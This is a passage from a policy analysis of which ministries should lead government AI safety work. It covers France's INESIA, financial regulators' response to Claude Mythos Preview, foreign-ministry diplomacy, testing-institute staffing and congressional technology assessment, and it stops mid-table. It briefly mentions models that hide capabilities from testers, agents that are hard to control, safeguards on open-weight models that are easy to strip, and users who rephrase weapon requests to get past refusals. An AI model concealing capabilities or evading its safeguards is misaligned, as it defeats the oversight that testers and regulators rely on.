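Critics of putting security agencies in charge of AI safety expect that researchers and the public will no longer be able to check the work, because these agencies classify it. They also think that agencies used to looking for enemies may neglect harms that have no attacker, such as a recruitment model that unfairly rejects women.

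The French programme only partly bears out the fear of secrecy. INESIA has promised open-source tools, yearly scientific meetings and competitions open to foreign participants, which is more than critics of a security office would expect. But tools are easier to publish than findings, and INESIA's openness will really be tested when it discovers that a model already in use across French companies is dangerous. Some secrecy would then be reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a weapon would also help anyone who wanted to build one. A security office that hosts testers can give them classified knowledge to check the model's answers against, which an ordinary ministry may be unable to do. The office could still publish the level of danger and an outline of the method while withholding the details needed to build the weapon.

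The criticism about social harms has more support. LeMagIT's account of the eleven projects mentions information manipulation but not discrimination, privacy or jobs. The defence is that other bodies handle these. The AI Act requires national regulators to deal with discrimination and other rights violations, and INESIA's tools should help them. This defence is stronger in France than it was when Kyle used it in Britain, because the regulators' duties come from European law and a French government reshuffle cannot remove them. But regulators without testers can do little to carry out those duties, and INESIA's members will decide which tools to build first.

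Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a different objection to putting security bodies in charge of AI safety when Britain renamed its institute. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to the approval of military AI systems before they were ready. She wanted safety evaluation to be independent of partnerships with industry. By that standard, the enterprise directorate's share in leading INESIA is as much a problem as the secretariat's, because the directorate's job includes promoting companies.

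### What the security secretariat added

The French security secretariat had plenty of access to national leaders in the autumn of 2026. It prepares the defence councils, where the president settles matters such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence, and on 14 October President Emmanuel Macron devoted a whole council to AI. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* reports that the president's office now ranks AI with nuclear and space technology as a strategic field.

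According to a Europe 1 report cited by Clubic, the council had long been scheduled when hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of supermarkets two nights before it met. The advance scheduling is modest evidence that a security secretariat can give AI a regular place on the leader's agenda, although incidents elsewhere over the summer may have prompted the original date.

On 19 November Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu met five ministers at the secretariat and announced a change in spending. He said that officials had for years chosen to spend on new digital services rather than better protection, and that the government would now put protection first, even if this delayed some new applications. Alliancy's *Menace cyber “grave et inédite”* also reports that the economy minister will use €200 million that the government announced in April to develop AI that detects attacks,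 simulates them and helps to respond.

Few governments have put safety ahead of adoption as plainly as Lecornu did in front of the economy and AI ministers, but by safety he meant protecting French computers. The €200 million is about fifteen times the budget of Inria's programme on evaluating AI systems. A security office had helped win money and attention for AI, but most of both went to problems its cybersecurity agency already handled.

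Its access to the president did not give it power over companies. France needed a law to impose cybersecurity duties, and its bill was two years late. The leaders of the National Assembly took the bill off the agenda again on the eve of a debate planned for 7 October. Deputies adopted it on 17 November but still had to agree a text with the Senate. The bill would require about 15,000 organisations to report incidents within 24 hours, and the most critical could be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. Deputies added software publishers in committee, so Clubic thinks the bill could also reach companies that develop AI tools. Even then, the duties would concern the security of their networks and products against attack and would not require them to show that a model will stay under control.

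### Finance: from Mythos to the stress test

Financial authorities took up AI safety because of one model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and central bankers immediately saw that a thief or hostile state could use such a tool to attack banks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned in New York that it could "crack" cybersecurity systems. According to City AM's *Bank of England*, he suggested that the threat to the world economy was as large as the threat from the war in Iran, but added that much was still unknown.

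The first official responses differed somewhat. On 22 April, an industry group that the Bank convenes met to discuss Mythos and declared the financial sector "prepared" (*UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, Bloomberg, 2026). A day later, *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* (Davidson, 2026) described a warning from the Bank and the trade body UK Finance that banks and insurers should use AI to strengthen their defences. By May, Sam Woods, who runs the Bank's supervisory arm, thought it "reasonable to expect quite significant disruption" (*UK regulator flags risks from powerful AI models disruptioning finance sector*, Business Today, 2026).

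On 15 May the Treasury, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, issued a joint statement on the hacking skills of the best models. It described these skills as "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The three authorities had reached a common public position within about six weeks, probably in part because they already share a routine for dealing with threats to banks.

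Bailey also used his international position. At his request, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the largest economies (CMS, *AI and Cyber Risk*, 2026). At the end of August he told the G20 that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). Finance officials were thus discussing a dangerous model with their foreign counterparts through a body created for banking crises, without needing a new treaty or summit.

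### What financial authorities could order

Supervisors can make banks test their defences, show how quickly they could restore a service and fix what the tests uncover. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies to assess cyber threats and, in some cases, to hire testers who imitate real attackers. Linklaters' *What Claude Mythos means for financial services firms operational resilience* describes similar British rules on keeping services running.

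The Bank of England used these existing powers in 2026. In July it started a forum in which banks with access to advanced models share what they learn with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is updating CBEST, which tests banks with simulated attacks based on intelligence about real ones. In October the industry group rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider, and the authorities planned a December exercise on handling several AI-related incidents at once. The Bank's 2027 stress test will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank will examine how firms and the whole sector respond, how soon they restore services, and how the disruption would affect financial stability.

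This approach suits a risk that nobody can measure well. The Bank can ask what would happen on the second day of a payments outage even if it doesn't know exactly how a model would break into the payment system. It can also see dangers that no single bank would notice, such as many banks depending on one software supplier. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 per cent of the financial firms that answered expected frontier AI's hacking capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, so supervisors had little need to persuade them that the subject mattered.

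Yet the authorities created no new duties, and none of their measures binds AI developers. The Bank and its partners published draft guidance on cyber risk in November, but according to Business Quarter it only clarifies how existing rules apply. Supervisors can reach a developer indirectly, for example by making banks demand proof from their suppliers, as the Emirati central bank does. Under British law, the Treasury can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which lets regulators directly set standards for the services it sells to banks. A developer might qualify if enough banks came to depend on its models. The standards would still be meant to protect banks, so any benefit to other users of the same model, such as hospitals, would be incidental.

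### What they could not judge

The Bank described a broader problem than it tried to address. In its *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026), it warned that AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had become more capable since July. It added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both singly and in interacting groups. The Bank was describing loss of control, which critics expect a ministry outside technology to overlook, but it treated the problem as a source of cyber and operational risk because its tools work on those.

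Those tools are also limited against open-weight models. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* summarises the Bank's argument that these models' safeguards are easier to disable or remove, and that the models can be cheaper to run. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has estimated that attacks using cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek can cost as little as $50 to $100 each (BIS). A supervisor can tell banks to prepare for thousands of cheap attacks, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and few other ministries could.

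A financial supervisor also can't easily tell whether the next model will be worse. Linklaters expects each generation to find flaws that earlier defensive tests missed, so a bank that passed in January might fail against a model released in June. A stress test for 2027 therefore needs a forecast of what AI will be able to do that year, which has to come from developers or a testing institute. When a columnist in the Daily Mail called the Bank's cyber defences unsophisticated, Bailey replied that it had the right expertise and worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*). His reply was about defending the Bank's own computers, and judging whether an unreleased model is safe takes different people.

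Bailey seems to recognise this. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that he called in November for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing models before and after release, which no central bank can provide alone. Events in 2026 partly support Sookman's argument that regulators should govern the uses of AI they already understand. Financial supervisors acted quickly and competently on behalf of banks, but they depended on others to find the danger.

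### Foreign affairs: China's two faces

Foreign ministries can put AI before other governments faster than anyone else. France chaired the UN Security Council in September 2026, and on the 23rd its fifteen members heard Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned the members that the leading models had developed capabilities nobody had anticipated. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents Barrot's account of the session, which the journal calls unprecedented. A testing institute could not have got Altman and Amodei a hearing at the Security Council, though it could have described those capabilities better.

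China gives its foreign ministry a larger role. The ministry published President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and has promoted it since. Its officials led the Chinese side at the first government talks on AI between China and the United States, in Geneva in May 2024. The ministry was also a main channel in July 2025, when China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and published an action plan for global AI governance.

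The 2023 initiative reflects the ministry's work. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have equal rights to develop it, and it opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. These are demands that one state makes of others, and they address American export controls and developing countries' hopes of getting the technology. The initiative does not specify how to test whether a model is under control.

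China's cyberspace regulator, not its foreign ministry, makes companies assess the security of public chatbots before launch. China also sent its vice-minister of science and technology, rather than a diplomat, to the 2023 Bletchley summit. Foreign governments may therefore hear one account of Chinese AI safety from diplomats and another from engineers. This division of responsibility helps Beijing because diplomats can make broad offers while other ministries keep control of the details. It also makes negotiation harder for foreign governments, since other bodies would have to carry out any cooperation on testing that the diplomats promise.

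### Germany's climate diplomacy as a test

Germany has tried something close to what supporters of non-technical leadership propose, but for climate policy. Its environment ministry had led international climate negotiations for decades. In December 2021, Olaf Scholz's new government moved that role to the Foreign Office under Annalena Baerbock, a leading Green politician. Baerbock soon appointed Jennifer Morgan, then head of Greenpeace International, as special envoy. In May 2025, Friedrich Merz's government returned the role to the environment ministry and did not replace Morgan.

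The argument for the transfer was that a foreign minister has embassies all over the world and can raise climate in talks about trade, energy or security, where an environment minister may not be present. The argument against it was that negotiators need detailed knowledge of emissions rules, carbon markets and domestic policy. Both arguments closely resemble the ones about AI.

At the 2022 climate summit, governments agreed to create a fund for countries damaged by climate change, and at the 2023 summit they called for a transition away from fossil fuels. Nearly 200 countries took part and the European Union negotiates as a bloc, so nobody can say with confidence how much the German Foreign Office contributed to either result. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began less than three months after the transfer, put energy at the top of foreign ministers' agendas and sent German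 ministers abroad in search of new gas supplies. The war probably affected German climate diplomacy more than the transfer did.

The transfer separated international climate negotiations from domestic climate policy, which went to the economy ministry at the same time. The government also split its main programme for climate projects abroad among three ministries, while the development ministry kept most of the wider budget for climate aid. The Foreign Office therefore led negotiations without controlling most of the money, and it could not itself ensure that Germany met the targets it urged on others. The 2025 change reunited domestic and international climate policy.

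The arrangement also lasted only as long as the government that made it. Baerbock and her party had wanted climate to be a foreign policy priority, and when they left office, the Foreign Office lost the role. An ambitious minister can use a prestigious ministry to promote an issue, but a successor who gives it lower priority is free to neglect it. An environment ministry has less room to neglect climate, because climate is a large part of its purpose. But the environment ministry had little power to stop the cabinet from taking the issue away in the first place.

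A ministry does not need prestige to succeed in diplomacy. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, chaired the first UN climate conference, held in Berlin in 1995, and secured a mandate for the negotiations that produced the Kyoto Protocol. Her later career as chancellor suggests that her own ability contributed to this success.

For AI, the loss of depth could be more serious than it was for climate. Any foreign ministry can read the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists review published evidence for all governments. But only the developer and a few testers have evidence about an unreleased AI model. Diplomats who lose touch with those testers cannot get that evidence from public reports.

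### Industry: Canada and Japan

Canada ties AI policy closely to economic policy. When Prime Minister Mark Carney created a Minister for Artificial Intelligence in 2025, Geist read it as a sign that AI was a core part of the government's economic strategy. Geist also doubted that public spending would achieve much, because Canada's would never be more than a "rounding error" in worldwide AI investment. By the same reasoning, safety work has a better claim on the budget than industrial subsidy, because a few million dollars can pay for a respected testing team but not for a rival to the largest American developers.

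Canada's budget, by contrast, favoured computing power over safety. In 2024 the government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, most of it for computing power. Only C$50 million of that, about 2 per cent, was for a safety institute, spread over five years, which might be enough for a small research body. In June 2026 Canada published a new AI strategy that focused on the economic benefits of adoption. Réseau d’analyse stratégique then asked four experts about AI's security risks and benefits in *Quels avantages ou risques en matière de sécurité avec l’IA?* (2026), a discussion the strategy's economic focus had left room for.

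The department's contacts with companies are useful for safety work, and Canada's institute also works with an established network of AI researchers, including Bengio's colleagues in Montreal. But after Parliament let the earlier AI bill lapse, the department had no law of its own for general-purpose AI. A minister whose job is to spread the use of AI has little reason to hurry a new law.

Japan shows that an economic ministry can define AI safety more broadly than a security ministry. Its AI safety institute is part of an information technology agency under the economy ministry, and the institute's 2024 guide to evaluating AI covers fairness, privacy, explainability and data quality as well as misuse and security. A company that wants customers to trust its product has to care about most of these. A trade official might see bias, which the British institute dropped, as a defect that will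 hurt sales.

An industry ministry concerned with commercial trust has good reason to deal with everyday faults, because customers will notice a chatbot that insults them or leaks their data. It has weaker commercial reasons to look for rare disasters that would harm people other than the customers. Customers are unlikely to notice that a model could help a stranger make a pathogen, and they may lose nothing if it does.

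Japan has also put the prime minister above the economy ministry. Under a law passed in 2025, the prime minister chairs an AI headquarters that includes the whole cabinet, while the testers stay where they were. The law has no penalties for companies. The government can investigate serious cases and give advice, but it relies on firms to cooperate. As in Britain after July 2026, AI policy has the head of government's authority behind it but includes no power to stop a model's release.

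### What each kind adds and loses

| Kind of ministry | What it adds | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Classified knowledge, crisis staff, regular time with leaders | Open results; harms without an attacker |
| Finance | Power to inspect and test banks; working links with foreign supervisors | Reach over developers; harms outside finance |
| Foreign affairs | Access to other governments; a stage for warnings | Daily contact with testers; control of domestic rules |
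| Industry | Contact with developers; attention to ordinary product faults | Willingness to delay a product; attention to rare disasters |

The losses in the table are tendencies, and several had exceptions in 2026. The Bank of England wrote about the control of AI agents, and France's security-led institute also plans to study agents. Officials outside technology departments can evidently understand the whole problem. Their actions depended much more on their powers than on their understanding, so the Bank tested banks and the French government spent on cyber defence.

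These ministries also act at different times. A testing body can find a dangerous capability before release, if the developer gives it access. A central bank later prepares companies for attacks that use the capability, and a foreign ministry can ask other countries to restrict it. If nobody finds the danger early, central banks and foreign ministries have much less information to act on. A skilled testing body is therefore more useful to the other ministries than they are to it, wherever the government puts it.

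The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers over developers of any body in the table, and it is part of a technology directorate rather than a security, finance or foreign ministry. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal from the European market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It has yet to show how firmly it will use these powers, and political pressure to help European companies could make it more lenient. But the AI Office has them because legislators wrote them into law, and the bodies close to the president in Paris and the prime minister in London have not yet gained such legal powers.

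## Does technical depth survive under non-technical leadership?

A new minister can change which questions a testing institute works on, but the institute's ability to answer them depends mostly on staff the minister may rarely meet. If responsibility for AI safety moves out of a technology department, how much technical depth is lost depends on how far down the organisation the change reaches.

### Ministers, senior officials and testers

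Technical knowledge matters in three layers of government. The minister sets priorities, wins funding and decides how to respond to findings. Senior officials, including the head of the institute, hire the technical leads, defend their budget and choose what reaches the minister. The testing unit designs the experiments, runs the models and interprets the results.

Few ministers of any background could do the testers' work. Even a minister who once trained neural networks would have no time to read the records of a week-long test, and knowledge of models from five years ago would be a poor guide to this year's. A government therefore needs its testing unit almost as much under an expert minister as under a lawyer.

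Technical depth can survive a change of leadership if the testers keep their staff, pay, computing power, access to models and right to publish. Experienced staff remember how earlier tests went wrong, which they may never have written down. Good pay lets the unit replace those who leave. Testers with too little computing power run each task fewer times and are less certain of the result. If they can't access a model before release, they find its dangers only after the public has it. Publishing lets outsiders find mistakes. It also helps the unit recruit, because researchers build their careers on published work.

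A testing unit can lose these things without changing ministry, as the American centre did at NIST, a highly technical host. The British institute changed ministry and kept testing the newest models. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that a technical host is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Senior officials can weaken good evidence even when nobody interferes with the testers. For example, testers might report that they found no dangerous capability, but had only four days and could not use the model's full set of tools. An official who does not see why the tools matter might shorten this to "no dangerous capability found in a brief test". The minister may eventually read only that the model passed.

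### Career officials and political appointees

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) offers an unusually large comparison of career civil servants and political appointees as leaders in US federal agencies. It uses the scores that President George W. Bush's administration gave to 614 federal programmes. Budget examiners and the agencies answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme, which produced a score out of 100. Results counted for half the score, and purpose, planning and management for the rest. Lewis then looked up who headed the bureau that ran each programme.

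Programmes under career officials scored about 70 on average. Those under appointees confirmed by the Senate scored 64, and those under political appointees in the senior civil service scored 59. Appointees tended to run more expensive programmes, which may be harder to manage, so Lewis controlled for each programme's size and type and for the politics when Congress created it. A gap of five to six points remained, about the distance between the 90th and 95th percentiles.

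Experience in the bureau and time in the job probably explain part of the gap between appointees and career officials. Chiefs who had worked in the bureau before they led it scored four to five points higher, and another ten months in the post added two or two and a half points. Career chiefs had served 38 months on average, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed appointees. Business experience and postgraduate degrees made no detectable difference. Programmes whose chiefs had fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice that gap.

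The scores are imperfect because the president's own budget office helped award them. Lewis thought any bias would favour the president's appointees, in which case the real gap is larger. But when he replaced the scores with the broad grades, such as "effective" and "adequate", he no longer found a reliable difference after applying all his controls. The results for experience and time in post were also weaker when he allowed for differences between departments.

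Later work by Nick Gallo and Lewis covered 1,016 programmes and separated the appointees by background. According to The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013), programmes run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by career officials. How leaders got the job may therefore matter as much as whether they are political appointees.

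This research applies better to the head of an AI safety institute than to the minister above it, because Lewis studied the heads of bureaus. It also measures management rather than technical skill, so a machine-learning professor appointed by the president would count as an appointee, and a career official with no technical training would count as a careerist. The studies support letting a capable institute head stay for years, and they suggest that the rapid changes of director at the American centre were harmful. They offer little evidence on whether an interior minister would do better than a technology minister.

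The British and American institutes were also new, so at first nobody had long experience in them. Their best early recruits had to come from universities and companies, and a strict preference for career officials would have kept those recruits out.

### Why governments appoint expert ministers

Researchers have studied expert leaders most closely in finance ministries. *Commitment or Expertise?* (Alexiadou and Gunaydin, 2018) examined finance ministers in 13 Western European democracies from 1980 to 2014. It defined a technocrat as someone with professional experience in economics, finance or academia who never held elected office, before or after the appointment, so an economist who sat in parliament counted as an expert but not a technocrat.

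After the 2008 financial crisis, the odds of having a technocrat as finance minister were roughly six to eight times higher than in stable years, and the odds of having a senior party figure rose about sixfold. The odds of having an expert of any kind did not rise reliably, though they should have if prime ministers wanted expertise in a crisis.

The two authors think prime ministers chose technocrats because they would carry out unpopular cuts. Professional economists care more about the opinion of other economists, while elected ministers risk losing voters. Differences between electoral systems are consistent with this. In a crisis, prime ministers turned to technocrats in countries where people vote for individual candidates, which makes a politician's personal popularity matter more, but preferred experienced politicians where parties control the candidate lists.

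Using 25 years of data on European ministers, Alexiadou also found more welfare cuts and looser labour laws under technocrats than under other ministers, including elected experts. In a study of 21 democracies, she and two colleagues found that appointing a technocrat in a crisis predicted lower government borrowing costs. Investors apparently took the appointment as a sign that the government would repay its debts, but their expectations do not measure how well the minister performed.

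The public may also value an expert minister's independence from political parties, not only their knowledge. *Why do people like technocrats?* (Marlier, Kaltenegger and Ennser-Jedenastik, 2025) describes a survey experiment with Austrian voters that varied ministers' expertise and party independence separately. People who ask for "an expert in charge" of AI may want someone who understands models, someone who is independent of any party, or both.

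For AI, these studies mainly help to explain a prime minister's choice of minister. Delaying a popular model could anger companies and voters, so a minister without an electoral career might be more willing to do it. But an AI expert's peers often work for the developers, and a minister who hopes to return to the field has a reason to be lenient with developers. Economists who became finance ministers could face a similar temptation with banks. The finance studies do not show that expert ministers judge technical evidence better, which is the most important question for technical depth.

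### When it pays officials to learn

A ministry can hire clever people and still lack expertise if they see no reason to learn the difficult parts of the job. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models this problem mathematically, dividing officials into "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about pay.

The model covers two periods. The legislature first decides how much discretion to give an official, meaning the range of policies the official may choose from. The official then decides whether to put in the effort to become an expert. At the end of the first period, the official can leave for a better-paid job outside government or try to stay, at some risk of being pushed out. In the second period, the legislature gives wider discretion to an official who has become an expert.

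Slackers never invest, because expertise brings them no extra pay and they intend to leave anyway. A zealot invests if the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

(1 − pq)A + p(B − g) > c

Here p is the chance of keeping the job, and q is the share of zealots among possible officials. A is the value to the official of making informed decisions now. B is the value of staying on as an expert with wide discretion rather than leaving the decision to an uninformed successor with little discretion. g is the pay given up by staying, and c is the cost of becoming an expert. The term pq reduces the immediate benefit because a successor might also have become an expert and made some of the same good decisions.

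In an invented example, a tester must spend a year learning to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. That counts as a loss of 10, and being better informed now counts as a gain of 4. Half of the possible replacements are zealots.

| Tester's situation | Chance of keeping the job | Value of staying as an expert | Pay given up | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
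| Secure job and real influence | 90% | 14 | 3 | 12.1 | Yes |
| Insecure job | 30% | 14 | 3 | 6.7 | No |
| Little influence | 90% | 7 | 3 | 5.8 | No |
| Much higher pay elsewhere | 90% | 14 | 8 | 7.6 | No |

In the top row, the immediate benefit is 4 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or 2.2, and the future benefit is 0.9 × (14 − 3), or 9.9, for a total of 12.1. Job security alone is not enough to make a tester invest, since the tester with little influence is just as secure and does not invest.

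A move to a more powerful ministry could therefore increase expertise if testers believe that their findings will change decisions. It could also reduce expertise if they expect the next prime minister to close a unit that this one created, or if they find that political staff near the leader decide what each test should look for. There seems to be no public survey of staff at the British or American institute on these questions.

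Gailmard and Patty limit their argument to skills that are worth more in a particular job than outside it. Much of a tester's skill is worth more outside government. A researcher who can find hidden abilities in a model, for example, could earn more at the company that built it. Knowing how to check a model's answers against classified information, or which test result would persuade a minister to act, is harder to sell to another employer. Secure jobs and influence should encourage officials to acquire this government-specific knowledge, but they will not close a large gap in pay.

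Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) address this gap with a later model of wages and promotion. They find that the personnel policies that keep committed experts differ a lot between agencies, depending on how much the private sector would pay for their expertise. A pay and promotion system designed for experts on farm subsidies will probably not suit an AI laboratory.

Gailmard and Patty also conclude that the experts who stay are the ones with strong views about policy, so a legislature cannot have experts who are also neutral. AI testing may be an example. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, many of the British institute's staff took a pay cut to join, worry privately about new AI systems and want more government intervention. A developer could reasonably ask whether such people design fair tests. Publishing the test methods would let others check, which is better than hiring people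 who do not care about the result.

### How Britain hired its testers

The AI Security Institute built a technical staff inside the civil service. According to its website in June 2026, it had more than 100 technical staff with experience in companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Besides the leaders from GCHQ and OpenAI, it employed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director, who the institute says had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its policy and operations teams included people from 10 Downing Street and the security services, who knew how to get findings to ministers.

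The AI Security Institute chooses technical recruits much as a company would. Its job advertisements describe one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding task, followed by two to four interviews, one of them with the leadership. In 2025, advertisements for technical posts generally offered a base salary and technical allowance totalling about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but low for a leading AI company. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into a pension, or about £17,400 a year on a base of £60,000. This generous pension mainly rewards people who stay, and young researchers may give it little thought.

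Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute has attracted excellent people despite lower pay and found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Keeping those people may be harder. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures that frustrate staff. Security clearance is also slow, and the rules can stop experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. Clearance could become a bigger problem under a security ministry, where more of the work is secret.

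The public figures leave out much of what an outsider would need to judge whether depth has lasted.

| Measure | Public information | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | More than 100 technical staff in June 2026 | Total staff, and so the technical share |
| Pay | Advertised ranges and the pension rate | What staff actually earn, and what leavers earn next |
| Secondments | Advertisements mention secondments and consulting contracts | How many people work on these terms, and who employs them |
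| Turnover | Announcements about senior leaders | Resignations among testers |
| Change since July 2026 | "More than 100" again in September, in Mint's account | An official count from after the move |

The repeated "more than 100" is weak evidence against a mass departure, but it could mean 105 people or 190. The most important missing figure is turnover among experienced testers. If 20 of them left and the institute hired 20 graduates, the headcount would stay the same, but the institute would lose much of its ability to notice when a model was hiding something. Secondments also matter, because a tester on loan from a developer brings current knowledge but may soon return to the company whose models the institute tests.

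The institute kept testing after the move despite changes in its leadership, but four or five months is too short to show whether the testers will stay. A researcher who disliked the new arrangement might wait for a project to finish before leaving, and the October funding might persuade others to stay.

### What a minister can do without technical training

A minister's work is mostly bargaining, and finance again gives some evidence that political experience helps. Alexiadou and Gunaydin review earlier research which found that finance ministers with cabinet experience or a senior party position were more effective policymakers. They knew how to win over other ministers and members of parliament. An AI minister who wants a law on testing has to persuade the finance ministry, the business ministry and the governing party, and knowing about neural networks will not help much with any of them.

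Lewis found something similar in one part of the American scores. Bureau chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14 points higher for clear purpose and sound design, but they did not get better results overall. They seem to have been good at turning politicians' wishes into a programme that others could understand. That skill is useful for a minister, but it does not replace good management at lower levels.

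A minister without technical training can also question specialists well. They might ask which result would have changed the testers' minds, what the developer did not let the testers try, or how the advice would differ if the test had missed something. A specialist may skip these questions because everyone in the field shares the same assumptions. A prime minister also finds it harder to supervise an expert, so a technically trained minister could hold on to a favourite theory of AI for longer than a lawyer would.

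*Technocrat or partisan cabinet ministers* describes an experiment with senior civil servants in Brazil, who rated ministers with policy expertise well and ministers with political experience badly in every role. In another experiment, presidential staff took almost the opposite view and considered experience in government, the legislature and a party essential. Each group may simply prefer ministers who resemble them or make their work easier.

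### When the evidence is weak

The greatest danger with a minister who lacks technical training is that they may mistake weak evidence for strong. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused all of 1,000 dangerous requests. Even if these were a fair sample of the dangerous requests users will make, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the model would give up to about 3,000 dangerous answers per million such requests.

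The sample is probably not fair either, because people who want help with a weapon will rephrase their requests, split them into harmless-looking parts or try a trick they found online. A tester would ask how hard the developer had tried to break the safeguards. A minister who does not know to ask this, and has no adviser who does, may rely on the developer to explain why its test was good enough.

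Technical training helps here, but less than a good testing unit does. A minister with a physics degree would probably spot the problem with 1,000 requests but might miss the problem with the sample. A minister with no scientific training could catch both if a tester were in the room and felt free to contradict the company. Senior officials matter so much because they decide whether the tester is there.

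Even a minister who understands the evidence may fail to act on it, as Japan's nuclear regulators did before Fukushima.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had its own body for explaining technology to people without technical training, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The staff wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. The reports usually set out several options and what each would involve, without recommending one.

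Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut the legislature's costs. The next year they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman who had run the glass company Corning, led a failed attempt to save the office, and it closed in September 1995.

Congress lost staff who could spend a year on a question, bring together experts who disagreed, and work out which disagreements mattered for a law. Members could still telephone scientists, but a senator who hears from a worried professor and a confident company executive on the same morning has no good way to weigh what they say. Legislators in that position may give too much credit to whichever witness speaks most clearly, which would favor companies because they can afford very good speakers.

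The office's critics thought Congress could manage without it. Major reports often took more than a year, and members sometimes had to vote before they arrived. Congress still had the Congressional Research Service, its auditors at the GAO and advice from the National Academies. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, argued that members could talk to scientists directly. Some conservatives also thought the office leaned left, and remembered its sceptical work in the 1980s on President Reagan's missile defence plan.

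The complaint about speed is serious for AI, because a report that takes 18 months may describe models that nobody uses any more. The claim that other bodies already did the OTA's work is weaker. The GAO began its own technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, which suggests that Congress came to miss at least some of what it lost by closing the OTA. Critics can reply that the GAO now does the job without a separate office. Nobody can confidently name a law that went wrong because the OTA had gone.

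The OTA ran no laboratory, so it is a better comparison for the officials who explain AI tests than for the people who carry them out. If a government lost the officials who turn test results into choices for a minister, it could end up like Congress after 1995 even if it kept every tester. The OTA's balanced board did not protect it from a new majority that wanted savings. Congress never repealed the 1972 law and could reopen the office by funding it, but it would have to find and train staff again.

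## How can several ministries share the issue without leaving it unowned?

Responding to a dangerous AI capability usually involves several ministries. If an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, the health ministry knows the hospital, a security agency can trace the intrusion and the testing institute understands the model. A cross-ministerial coalition is a group of ministries that share work on one issue, with or without a formal lead. Each member may assume that another is responsible, as Geist feared in Canada.

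### Four forms of coordination

Under the lead-department model, one ministry is responsible for a risk and coordinates the others. A cabinet committee of the ministers concerned makes decisions that bind all their departments. An interministerial unit has staff from several ministries and its own budget. The head of government can also appoint a coordinator, often called a "czar", to get ministries to work together.

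| Form | Main powers | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lead department | Drafts policy, spends its own budget, answers to parliament | Authority over other ministries |
| Cabinet committee | Settles disputes for the whole government | Staff who work on the issue every day |
| Interministerial unit | Hires specialists and pays for the work | A senior minister with a reason to defend it |
| Coordinator or "czar" | Calls ministries together and reports to the leader | Money and legal powers |

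Governments often combine these forms. Burnham's AI committee sits above a taskforce, and Trump's Super Intelligence Force is a committee chaired by a coordinator. Combining forms can make up for what each one lacks, but it also gives officials more places to send a difficult decision.

### Negative and positive coordination

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two ways ministries can work together. In negative coordination, one ministry drafts a proposal and the others check only whether it would harm their interests. In positive coordination, the ministries combine their powers, look for the policy with the greatest total benefit and agree on how to share the burden.

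Scharpf and Mohr (1994) recall in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* that Scharpf and Renate Mayntz found mostly negative coordination in the German federal government in the 1970s. Ministries designed their proposals to avoid objections, because the cabinet was generally unwilling to act while they disagreed.

In an invented example, three ministries are choosing a rule for AI agents in hospitals. Each number is the amount a ministry would gain or lose compared with no change.

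| Option | Technology | Interior | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
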